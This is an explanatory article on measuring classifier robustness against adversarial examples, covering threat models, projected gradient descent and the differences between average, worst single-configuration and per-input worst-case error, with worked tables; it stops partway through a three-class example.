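# Expected and Worst-Case Error in Testing Classifiers Against Tuned Adversarial Attacks

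## How a classifier is attacked and what the resulting number means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, an email or a record of network traffic, it returns a label such as "truck", "spam" or "intrusion". Developers train it on inputs whose correct labels they know, then test it on others they held back. The share of these it gets wrong is its clean error. Neural networks often have a low clean error, but this is a poor guide to how often they err when someone chooses inputs to cause mistakes.

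Small, deliberate changes to an input are often enough to change the label a classifier gives it. According to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), researchers had fooled simple spam filters this way by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. The changed inputs are called adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as inputs designed to force a machine learning system into wrong outputs. A classifier that resists them is robust. To measure robustness, a tester usually acts as the attacker, changing each test input as harmfully as the rules allow and counting the errors. A weak attack can miss errors that a stronger one would cause, and NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed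 against stronger ones.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The network is old, but it is a convenient example because its record under attack is simple and public. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The group attacked the images during training and had the network learn from the attacked versions, a method known as adversarial training. The finished network labels 87.3% of unmodified test photographs correctly, so its clean error is 12.7%.

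### What the attacker may do

Before anyone attacks the network, someone has to write a threat model, which defines what counts as a fair attack. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A malware author, for example, wants the detector to label a malicious file as harmless. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but testers make it partly because they want to know the worst case and partly because of an old principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

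For images, the usual limit on capability is a norm ball. Take the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any one of their 3,072 numbers, which mathematicians call the ℓ∞ norm of the difference. The ball of radius ε around a photograph x then contains every image within distance ε of it:

S(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

For the CIFAR-10 network, ε is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. This ball is shaped like a box because each number can move up or down by as much as 8, independently of the others. Other norms give other shapes. The ℓ2 norm limits Euclidean distance, and ℓ0 limits how many of the numbers can change.

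The radius has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, since otherwise a changed answer would not be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues point out that at a radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The ball may not resemble attacks outside the laboratory. NIST describes how researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede the mismatch but defend the ball as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker. Passing the test does not show that a model would withstand such an attacker.

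### Why the attack climbs a substitute

The tester cares about the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of this loss over the test set is the error. The attacker tries to find a point in S(x) where the 0-1 loss is 1.

The attacker cannot try every point in the box around a photograph, because the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners alone. The attacker needs a direction to move in, and the 0-1 loss does not provide one. The loss is flat except for a jump where the label changes, so its gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each of the 3,072 numbers) is zero at nearly every point. An image that is almost misclassified has the same loss of 0 as one that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin.

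Attacks therefore climb a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The network computes a score zₖ for each class k, called a logit, and answers with the highest. With y as the correct class, the two common surrogates are

cross-entropy: −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

margin loss: −z_y + (the largest zₖ among the wrong classes)

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that cross-entropy and the margin loss perform about equally well on most models. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, preferred the margin loss as easier to optimise. The margin loss is also above zero exactly when the answer is wrong, whereas cross-entropy has no single threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones. With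 ten classes, a cross-entropy above ln 10 (about 2.3) guarantees an error and one below ln 2 (about 0.7) guarantees a correct answer, but for values in between, the answer can be right or wrong. An attack therefore uses the surrogate loss to guide its search and the 0-1 loss to check whether the search has succeeded.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard way to do the climbing is projected gradient descent (PGD). For one photograph x with correct label y, it runs as follows.

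1. Pick a random point x₀ inside the box S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss at the current point, using the same machinery that trains the network but leaving the weights alone.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move each of the 3,072 numbers by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever a number has left the box, put it back on the nearest edge. Clip it to the legal pixel range as well.
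5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, stopping early if the network gives a wrong answer.
6. If it never does, start again from a new random point, as often as the budget allows.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss; in effect it goes uphill.

Mądry and colleagues used α = 2 and 7 steps on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8. A pixel with a value of 120 may then range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 115 and the slope stays positive throughout, six steps raise it to 127. The seventh would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and simpler attack, takes a single step of length ε from the original image.

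The restarts matter because the surrogate usually has several peaks. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a toy classifier with one numerical input and three classes. Around a correctly labelled x, the margin loss rises towards both ends of the permitted interval, but it rises far enough to change the label only at the left end. A search that starts to the left of x finds the error, while one that starts to the right climbs to the right end and fails. One random start therefore finds the error half the time, and two find it three times in four.

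How much the starting point matters depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well on their own networks, though restarts did find more errors. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps from one start and 90.4% under 40 steps from each of 20 starts. The conjecture does not hold for every network. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied networks whose training had distorted the loss surface, and found that for some images only a rare starting point led to an error.

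The tester has to choose settings such as the number of steps and their size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD, uses 20 steps of a quarter of ε each, a random start and three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each input. *The Shape of Events* (2026) takes ten steps and sets the step size α to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. The whole path is 2.5ε long, slightly more than the width of the box, so the search can reach any edge from anywhere inside it.

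| Setting | What the tester decides | Published choices |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | Which smooth quantity to climb | Cross-entropy in *The Shape of Events*; margin loss in Uesato and colleagues |
| Update rule | How to turn a gradient into a move | Sign of the gradient in Mądry and colleagues; Adam, an optimiser common in training, in Uesato and colleagues |
| Step size | How far to move each time | 2 out of 255 in Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10; ε/4 in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* |
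| Number of steps | How long to keep climbing | 7 and 20 in Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10; 10 in *The Shape of Events* |
| Starting point | Where to begin | A random point in the ball in Mądry and colleagues |
| Restarts | How often to begin again | 3 in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*; up to 20 in Mądry and colleagues on MNIST |

A configuration is one attack algorithm with all its settings fixed. Changing any row of the table gives a different configuration, even if both are called PGD. A setting can be a rule instead of a constant. For example, Auto-PGD, a variant described in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), adds momentum and starts with a step size of 2ε, which it halves when too few recent steps have raised the loss.

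The threat model defines what the attacker may do, including the perturbation limit ε, so raising ε changes the error being measured. The configuration determines how hard and how cleverly the tester searches for attacks within those limits. Adding more steps to the search only improves the estimate of the same error.

### What a count of errors proves

Suppose PGD turns a photograph of a ship into an image that the network labels "truck". We can check that the new image lies inside the box and that the label is wrong, which proves that the threat model permits an error on this photograph. If PGD fails, we can't tell from the failure alone whether no image in the box fools the network or the search missed one by reaching the wrong local maximum of the loss.

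Adding up over the test set carries the asymmetry into the final score. Call the share of inputs for which any error exists within the threat model, found or not, the true worst-case error. An attack can find only errors that exist, so

error under attack ≤ true worst-case error

Robust accuracy is one minus the error under attack, over all test inputs. Attacks give a lower bound on the true error, so the accuracy they measure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The attack's output does not show how tight the bound is, and Mosbach and colleagues warn that it can be arbitrarily loose.

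Stronger attacks raised the lower bound on the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case error. The network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, so its worst-case error on those test images is at least 43.9%. Seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%, which raised the bound to 50.0% and then 54.2%. All three bounds hold for the same unchanged network under the same threat model. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from the same laboratory's public challenge to 44.03%, though that model may not be exactly the same network.

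A classifier may therefore score well under attack either because it has few errors within the threat model or because it has many that this attack is bad at finding. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case error and its error under that attack. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because doing so requires knowing the true worst-case error, which the attack is used to estimate.

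A bound from the other side requires a mathematical proof that no point in the box causes an error. Such proofs exist, but in 2018 Mosbach and colleagues found that the guarantees were usually too weak to be useful unless the network had been trained to provide them. In 2025, NIST still listed computational complexity as the drawback of formal verification. For most networks, the tester has only the bound from the attack.

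### Why random sampling is easier

These problems don't arise with clean error, because the fraction of mistakes on a random sample of test photographs is an unbiased estimate of the error on all photographs of that kind. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of photographs sampled. If p is 12.7%, the standard error is about one percentage point with a thousand photographs and about a third of a point with ten thousand.

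The average error under random noise inside the box is just as easy to estimate. The tester draws some noise, adds it and takes the mean. The result is usually reassuring, but it doesn't measure the worst-case error. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) notes that the same classifiers that fail under worst-case changes are fairly robust to random ones. An attacker can still find errors that are rare in the box. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching such a failure.

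An attack score involves both kinds of problem. It is an average over photographs, which can be estimated from a sample as usual, but each photograph also requires a maximum over the box, and a search that stops short of that maximum underestimates it. Uesato and colleagues note that ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of expected loss, while the loss under an attack is biased downwards. Attacking ten times as many photographs with the same weak configuration makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias.

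The bias can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions in network traffic. They ran ten-step PGD with five step sizes, kept everything else fixed, and averaged the accuracy over values of ε from 0 to 0.3. Average accuracy was 0.776 with a step of 0.005 and 0.674 with a step of 0.1. Under FGSM it was 0.713, so a tester who used only the 0.005 step would have found PGD weaker than FGSM. Ten steps of 0.005 can move an input by at most 0.05, a sixth of what the threat model allows at ε = 0.3. The gap between settings can be much larger. Mosbach and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy for one MNIST network under PGD's default settings and 5.0% with tuned settings and 10,000 restarts.

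## Choosing which error to measure

Suppose a tester runs PGD on the same thousand photographs with three step sizes and gets three error rates. The tester could report one of the rates, their average, the largest, or the share of photographs on which at least one run succeeded. These figures can differ by tens of percentage points. They also correspond to different attackers, so the tester has to decide which attacker matters.

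### Definitions and their order

Take a set of configurations, all under one threat model, and test inputs x₁ to xₙ. Let e(a, xᵢ) be the 0-1 loss on xᵢ after an attack with configuration a. For now, treat the random starting point as one of the fixed settings, so that repeating a run gives the same result. The five errors are then

fixed-attack error of a: E(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ e(a, xᵢ)

average error across configurations: Σₐ w(a) · E(a), with weights w(a) ≥ 0 that add up to 1

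worst single-configuration error: maxₐ E(a) = maxₐ [ (1/n) Σᵢ e(a, xᵢ) ]

per-input worst-case error: (1/n) Σᵢ [ maxₐ e(a, xᵢ) ]

true worst-case error: (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 if any x′ in S(xᵢ) causes an error, otherwise 0 ]

The weight w(a) is the share of attacks that the tester expects to use configuration a. To compute the worst single-configuration error, the tester averages the error over inputs for each configuration and takes the highest average. To compute the per-input worst-case error, the tester instead picks the most harmful configuration for each input and then averages over inputs.

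The list runs from smallest to largest, except for the individual fixed-attack errors. The average error is a weighted average of the values E(a), so it is at least the smallest E(a) and at most the largest. A particular fixed-attack error can be above or below the average, so the ordering has to start from the smallest one.

The worst single-configuration error is at most the per-input worst-case error. For any configuration a and input xᵢ, e(a, xᵢ) is at most the maximum error on xᵢ over all configurations, because a is one of them. Averaging over the inputs preserves the inequality, so E(a) is at most the per-input worst-case error. This is true of every configuration, including the one with the largest E(a).

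The last comparison holds because an attack that obeys the threat model can find only errors that exist, so every input that counts towards the per-input worst-case error also counts towards the true one. Altogether,

smallest fixed-attack error ≤ average error ≤ worst single-configuration error ≤ per-input worst-case error ≤ true worst-case error

The fixed-attack errors also limit the per-input figure from above. The maximum of several zeros and ones is never more than their sum. Averaging over the inputs gives a version of what probability textbooks call the union bound, and since no share can exceed 1,

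largest E(a) ≤ per-input worst-case error ≤ min( 1, Σₐ E(a) )

The per-input error equals the lower limit when the most successful configuration breaks every input that the others break. It equals the sum when no two configurations break the same input. Three configurations with errors of 5% each could therefore have a per-input error anywhere from 5% to 15%, and three with errors of 40% each could have one from 40% to 100%. The separate error rates alone don't determine where in the range the per-input error falls.

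### Ten inputs and three configurations

The table below shows an invented test with ten inputs and three configurations, called A, B and C. A 1 marks a wrong answer. The classifier gets input 10 wrong even without an attack.

| Input | No attack | A | B | C | At least one of A, B, C | Any error within the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
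| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error | 10% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 80% |

The fixed-attack errors are 40%, 40% and 30%. Their equally weighted average is 36.7%, and the worst single-configuration error is 40%. Seven inputs have a 1 in at least one of the three attack columns, so the per-input worst-case error is 70%. In the last column, we assume that an exact search found an error for input 7 and proved that inputs 8 and 9 have none, so the true worst-case error is 80%. A report could therefore give the robust accuracy from these three runs as 63.3%, 60% or 30%, when the true figure is 20%.

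From the three attack errors alone, we can conclude only that the per-input error is at least 40%, the largest of the three, and at most 100%, since they add up to 110%. Knowing the clean error lowers the upper limit to 10 + 30 + 30 + 20 = 90%, because all three columns include input 10, which should be counted only once.

After B has run, C breaks two inputs that B misses, as many as A would add. B and C together therefore break 60% of the inputs, the same share as A and B. A tester short of computing time might overlook this and drop C because it looks like the weakest configuration.

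The average can also fall when the tester adds a configuration. Suppose the tester adds a configuration D that is too weak to cause any new errors, so that only input 10 counts as an error under D. The average falls from 36.7% to 30%, although the classifier is the same and the attacker can still use the other configurations. The worst single-configuration error stays at 40% and the per-input error at 70%. Adding configurations can raise these two figures but never lower them.

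The choice of error measure can change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose a second classifier gets the same five inputs wrong under A, B and C. Its worst single-configuration error is 50%, which is worse than the first classifier's 40%, but its per-input error is also 50%, which is better than the first classifier's 70%.

### Attack bundling

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued for the per-input maximum under the name "attack bundling". The report introduced a tool for combining attacks from CleverHans, a software library. Much of the report is about how papers on adversarial examples present their results. Goodfellow criticized two common kinds of table and proposed bundling instead.

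A "many attack table" lists only the error under each attack. In Goodfellow's invented example, a defended model has an error of 1% without attack and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The defence has failed, since an attacker would use the third attack, but the good results against the other two may reassure a reader. Goodfellow does consider such tables useful for diagnosis. If a model resists gradient-based attacks but fails against adversarial examples made on a different model, its gradients are probably unreliable for finding adversarial examples, a fault called gradient masking.

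A "worst attack table" adds a column with the largest error in the row, here 99%. This worst single-configuration error fits an attacker who tries many algorithms and then deploys the one with the highest error rate. Goodfellow considers it enough to show that a defence is broken, but not that one works, because the largest error in the row may be far below the true worst-case error.

With bundling, the attacker runs every attack on every input and keeps the best adversarial example found for each input. The tester counts errors only after this choice, so the result is the per-input worst-case error. Goodfellow recommends reporting this figure when measuring the strength of a defence, and considers each attack's separate error rate necessary only for comparing attacks.

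The argument against the worst attack table rests on an extreme case in which each of n attacks breaks exactly one of n inputs, and no two attacks break the same input. Each attack has an error of 1/n, so the largest error in the row is also 1/n. But every input has an attack that breaks it, so the bundled error is 100%. With ten attacks the table shows 10%, and with a thousand it shows 0.1%. As n grows, the underestimate approaches 100 percentage points.

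Goodfellow also states that the largest error in the row equals the true worst-case error if a single algorithm does as well as possible on every input. The bundled figure equals it under a weaker condition, that for each input some algorithm in the set does as well as possible. This condition can still fail, as it does for input 7 in the table above.

The construction proves that the gap can be enormous, but not that it usually is, and the gap in Goodfellow's own experiment was small. The classifier was an MNIST network with some resistance to attack, and the threat model let each pixel move by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.1, and another took 1,000 steps of 0.04. The experiment measured how often the network gave wrong answers with confidence above each of a range of thresholds. The 1,000-step attack was stronger than the 40-step attack. A bundle of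 both, with random noise added to guard against gradient masking, was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Bundling several restarts of each attack strengthened the result further.

Goodfellow points out that random restarts are a form of bundling, because n restarts amount to n attacks that differ only in where they begin. A tester who runs PGD from several starting points and keeps the worst result for each photograph is already taking a per-input maximum. Extending that maximum to other settings and algorithms follows the same logic.

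In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included Goodfellow, made the same recommendation. They write it in terms of accuracy, with f equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tester should report

mean over inputs x of [ min over attacks a of f(a(x)) ]

and not

min over attacks a of [ mean over inputs x of f(a(x)) ]

The expressions use the minimum because the attacker wants low accuracy. Subtracting the upper expression from 1 gives the per-input worst-case error, and subtracting the lower one from 1 gives the worst single-configuration error.

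Carlini and colleagues give another reason for preferring the per-input figure. Papers sometimes conclude that defence 1 is better against attack X and defence 2 is better against attack Y, which is of little use if X is strong and Y is weak. If testers use the most effective attack for each input, they can compare the two defences on one number, as long as the threat model is the same. But Carlini and colleagues also concede that the result for the single worst attack is often very close to the per-input bound in practice.

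### How large the gap is in practice

The best evidence for that concession comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack counts an input as an error if at least one attack succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. One increases cross-entropy, and the other increases a rescaled margin loss, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. The paper reports accuracy under each attack and under all four combined, so readers can directly compare the worst single-configuration error with the per-input error.

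Expected and worst-case error differ by 0.3 percentage points or less for 38 of the 46 classifiers in the main results. The largest difference is about 2.2 points. The table below compares that classifier, which Wang and Zhang published in 2019, with the public CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's laboratory, whose errors differ by 0.2 points. In both cases, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The errors are one minus the published accuracies, and the expected error is an average with equal weights.

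| Error on CIFAR-10 | Mądry laboratory's model | Wang and Zhang's model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 55.3% | 30.4% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted margin loss | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| FAB | 55.3% | 70.9% |
| Square Attack | 46.9% | 33.2% |
| Average of the four | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Worst single configuration | 55.7% | 70.9% |
| Per-input worst case | 56.0% | 73.1% |

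Wang and Zhang's model has a slightly lower average error than the other model, but its error is about 15 to 17 points higher on either worst-case measure. Two of the four attacks do poorly on it and pull its average error down. Wang and Zhang had reported 66.9% robust accuracy, an error of 33.1%, which is close to what these two weaker attacks find. For this model, the error under the worst single configuration is almost 20 points above the average, and the per-input error is another two points higher.

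Even though the gap is small, a tester has to run several attacks to find the strongest one, because it differs between classifiers. The targeted version of Auto-PGD was strongest on most of the CIFAR-10 models, but Square Attack was strongest on eight of the nine MNIST models. On a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no errors beyond those the classifier already made, whereas Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4% and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. After running the attacks, the tester can calculate the per-input figure from a record of which inputs each attack succeeded on, without further runs.

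The gap widens when the configurations succeed on different inputs. Croce and Hein note that two attacks can leave a model with similar accuracy but break different points. This happens even with random restarts of the same attack. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, using 20 random starts instead of one raised the error from 6.8% to 9.6%. No start is better than another on average, so each of the 20 would have scored around 6.8% alone. Their per-input maximum was about 40% higher because the attack succeeded on some digits only from certain starting points.

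Attacks that aim for one wrong class can behave the same way. An attack that always aims for "truck" may succeed on ships and cars but fail on frogs, for which another target might work. If a tester counts each target class as a separate configuration, the largest fixed-attack error may be modest and the per-input error high. Counting the whole series of targets as one configuration, as in AutoAttack, makes the maximum over targets part of the fixed-attack error. The gap between the two errors therefore depends partly on how the tester groups targets into configurations. The per-input error is the same under either grouping because it comes from the same attempts.

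*AttackBench* (2024) measured the gap over all perturbation sizes at once. For each of 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, it plotted accuracy against the perturbation limit ε and compared the curve with a combined one, based on the smallest successful change that any attack found for each input. A score of 100% means that an attack matched the combined curve exactly. Across five CIFAR-10 models, the best single attack scored 98.4% under the ℓ0 norm, 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞. These scores are ratios of areas, so they can't be converted into a gap in error at one value of ε. They do suggest that one well-chosen attack comes close to the combined result, but that no attack is best on every input.

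Even a tiny gap would not show that the search was complete, because all the attacks may miss the same errors. Carlini and colleagues call the worst attack's result close to the per-input bound, but both may still be far from the true worst-case error. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, for example, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of attacks from a different pool and compared them with AutoAttack on a thousand images per model. On one classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, AutoAttack found an error of 79.7% under an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, while the new set found 84.5%. Both are per-input figures, so AutoAttack had missed errors on at least 4.8% of the images.

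The new set's advantage did not hold under ℓ∞ limits, where AutoAttack found more errors by an average of 0.2 points over 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had not used in choosing their attacks. A per-input worst-case error is the worst case over a list of configurations, and a different list can give a higher or lower figure, so the figure means little without the list.

### Which attacker each error describes

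An attacker who cannot adapt has one tool with fixed settings, such as a script someone else wrote. If the tester knows which tool it is, the fixed-attack error predicts how often this attacker will succeed. But Carlini and colleagues think it is of very limited use to evaluate a defence against attackers who don't adapt to it. They also doubt that many realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, so a defence that holds only against the shorter attack offers little protection.

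The worst single-configuration error suits an attacker who can compare configurations beforehand but has to use one for a whole campaign. Goodfellow describes a close case, in which the attacker has a perfect copy of the model but does not know the starting input in advance and has little time once it arrives. This attacker can try configurations on other inputs beforehand, choose the one that does best overall, and run it once on each input that arrives. The per-input error would exaggerate the danger, because the attacker has no time to choose a configuration for each input. Even the worst single-configuration error slightly overstates the danger, because the tester picks the best configuration using the test inputs, while the attacker has to pick it using other inputs.

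An attacker with a private copy of the classifier and enough time can try every configuration on every input and submit only the versions that work. The per-input worst-case error measures this attacker's success. Banning accounts that seem to be testing attacks helps little, as Goodfellow notes, because the failed attempts all happen on the attacker's own machine. An attacker without the weights can run the same search on the real system if the threat model allows queries to it, but bans on suspicious accounts then become a real obstacle. This reasoning assumes that an input that works once will work again, which a randomised classifier does not guarantee.

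An attacker with no access to the model at all can still choose between attacks for each input. Goodfellow suggests that this attacker could test the candidates on several stand-in models and submit the one that fools the most of them. For a given set of candidates, the success rate can't exceed the per-input figure, and it will usually be lower because the attacker will sometimes choose wrongly.

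Other attackers have a limited number of tries on each input, with feedback after each one. In the ten-input example, an attacker with one try gets at most 40% if they must use the same configuration on every input. With two tries, the attacker can reach 60% by running A and then B. Trying all three configurations gives 70%. For a system that locks an account after two failures, an evaluator could therefore justify reporting an error between that of the worst single configuration and the full per-input figure, provided the attacker has no private copy to practise on.

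None of these figures covers an attacker who knows a configuration that the tester did not try. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends as long as it takes to develop the best possible attack. This attacker achieves the true worst-case error, which is 80% in the example. The per-input worst-case error is the closest to this that a tester can compute from attacks, so it is the sensible default for a security test.

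Worst-case error is also the natural choice for testers who have no particular attacker in mind. Some want to know how badly a system could behave in conditions that nobody foresaw, and others want to measure how far machine perception is from human perception. Carlini and colleagues argue that these purposes, like security, require a sense of the system's maximum vulnerability.

A wider threat model can require an even stricter error. The position paper *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) considers attackers who can make several kinds of change, and defines an error for those who apply them one after another to the same image. A classifier might label an image correctly after a small rotation or a small change of colour, but fail when both are applied. A maximum over the separate attacks would miss this error. If the threat model permits such combinations, the tester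 needs to include them among the configurations.

### When an average is the right answer

An average is appropriate when nobody chooses the configuration in response to the classifier or the input. The clearest case is when the tester knows how often each attack occurs. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) expresses this case as an expected error over the known frequencies. Suppose a company's records show that 50% of attacks use configuration A, 30% use B and 20% use C. If the company's inputs resemble the ten in the table, the expected error on attacked inputs is 0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%.

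This forecast holds only if attackers choose their tool independently of the input. If the people who use C apply it only to inputs like 1 and 6, they succeed every time, not 30% of the time. The forecast also soon goes out of date if attackers react to failure. Those who use C may switch to A once they notice that A works more often, and a forecast based on the old frequencies then underestimates the error.

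Weighting every attack on a list equally also assumes that the attacks are equally frequent, and the weight each type of attack receives depends on how the tester draws up the list. If the list contains PGD at five step sizes and one gradient-free attack, an unweighted average gives PGD five sixths of the weight. A tester without evidence about frequencies has little reason to prefer this average to one with different weights.

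Average error is also useful for studying trade-offs. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied classifiers that face several kinds of change to their inputs, such as pixel noise and rotation. They find that the average error over these kinds most clearly captures how robustness to one trades off against robustness to another. For security, they consider it more natural to let the adversary pick the worst change for each input. The error against such an adversary is never smaller than the average, so the lower bounds they prove for average error also apply to the worst case.

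A different average is useful for deciding whether to deploy a robust classifier at all, because most systems also receive inputs that nobody has tampered with. If a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, then

overall error = (1 − q) × clean error + q × error under attack

The error under attack should still match what the attacker can do, and for an attacker with a private copy of the model, that is the per-input error. In the CIFAR-10 table, the model from Mądry's laboratory has a higher clean error than Wang and Zhang's model (12.9% against 7.2%) but a lower per-input error (56.0% against 73.1%). The two models have equal overall error when q, the share of inputs that attackers supply, is about 25%. Below that share, Wang and Zhang's model makes fewer mistakes in total, even though it is much easier to attack.

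The comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. Carlini and colleagues accept that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much when attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share in this example falls from 25% to about 3%. Both per-input figures are lower bounds, so a stronger attack on either model would move the break-even point.

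## Scoring an attempt: the 0-1 loss and which inputs count

Each of the five errors is an average of zeros and ones from the 0-1 loss at the attacked input. When comparing configurations, a tester can choose the wrong one by preferring the highest surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy.

### Why a higher surrogate loss can mean fewer errors

Cross-entropy works well in training because lowering it limits how high the error can be. A wrong answer always has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is never below the 0-1 loss. This reason does not apply to attacks, which raise cross-entropy, because raising an upper bound on the error does not force the error to rise.

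*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and gives an extreme case. If the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over K classes, with the correct class slightly ahead, its answer is right but the cross-entropy is close to ln K, or 6.9 for a thousand classes. If the correct class instead has just under half of the probability and one wrong class has just over half, the cross-entropy is only about 0.7, even though the answer is wrong. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy and could reach either point would therefore return the first, which is not an error.

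Averaging cross-entropy over inputs can also mislead. Suppose two configurations attack a ten-class classifier on ten inputs. The first raises cross-entropy to 20 on one input and leaves it at 0.5 on the other nine. The second raises it to 2.4 on five inputs and leaves it at 0.5 on the other five. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.3 guarantees an error and one below 0.7 guarantees a correct answer, so the first configuration causes one error and the second causes five. But the first has the higher average cross-entropy, 2.45 against 1.45.

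Surrogate losses also have no common scale. Doubling every logit doubles the margin loss without changing any prediction, and a cross-entropy of 2 is not comparable with a margin loss of 2. Error counts are comparable under the same threat model.

### From the error that matters to the error a tester measures

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, place the choice of surrogate in a chain of three compromises. Write P(x) for all the images that people would perceive as almost the same as x, and S(x), as before, for the set that the threat model allows. The chain consists of four risks, each an average of the 0-1 loss over inputs:

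R₁: the loss at the most harmful point in P(x)

R₂: the loss at the most harmful point in S(x)

R₃: the loss at the point in S(x) where the surrogate is highest

R₄: the loss at the point that the actual search returns

R₂ is the true worst-case error, and R₄ is a fixed-attack error. The differences between neighbours add up to the whole gap:

R₁ − R₄ = (R₁ − R₂) + (R₂ − R₃) + (R₃ − R₄)

The first gap comes from the allowed set. Nobody can write down P(x) exactly, so the tester replaces it with something computable, such as a norm ball. Xia and colleagues sketch a classifier with R₂ = 0 and R₁ = 1, which makes no errors inside the ball but can be fooled on every input by a point just outside it. The second gap comes from the surrogate, and would remain even if the search were perfect. The third comes from the search, which may stop short of the surrogate's highest point. Gradient masking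 is an extreme case of this gap. Obscurity, as Uesato and colleagues defined it, equals R₂ − R₄, the sum of the second and third gaps.

### A three-class example

To show that the second gap exists, Xia and colleagues use a classifier with two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and three classes. Its logits are

z₀ = 0.2x₀ + 0.8x₁

z₁ = 0.9x₀ + 0.4x₁

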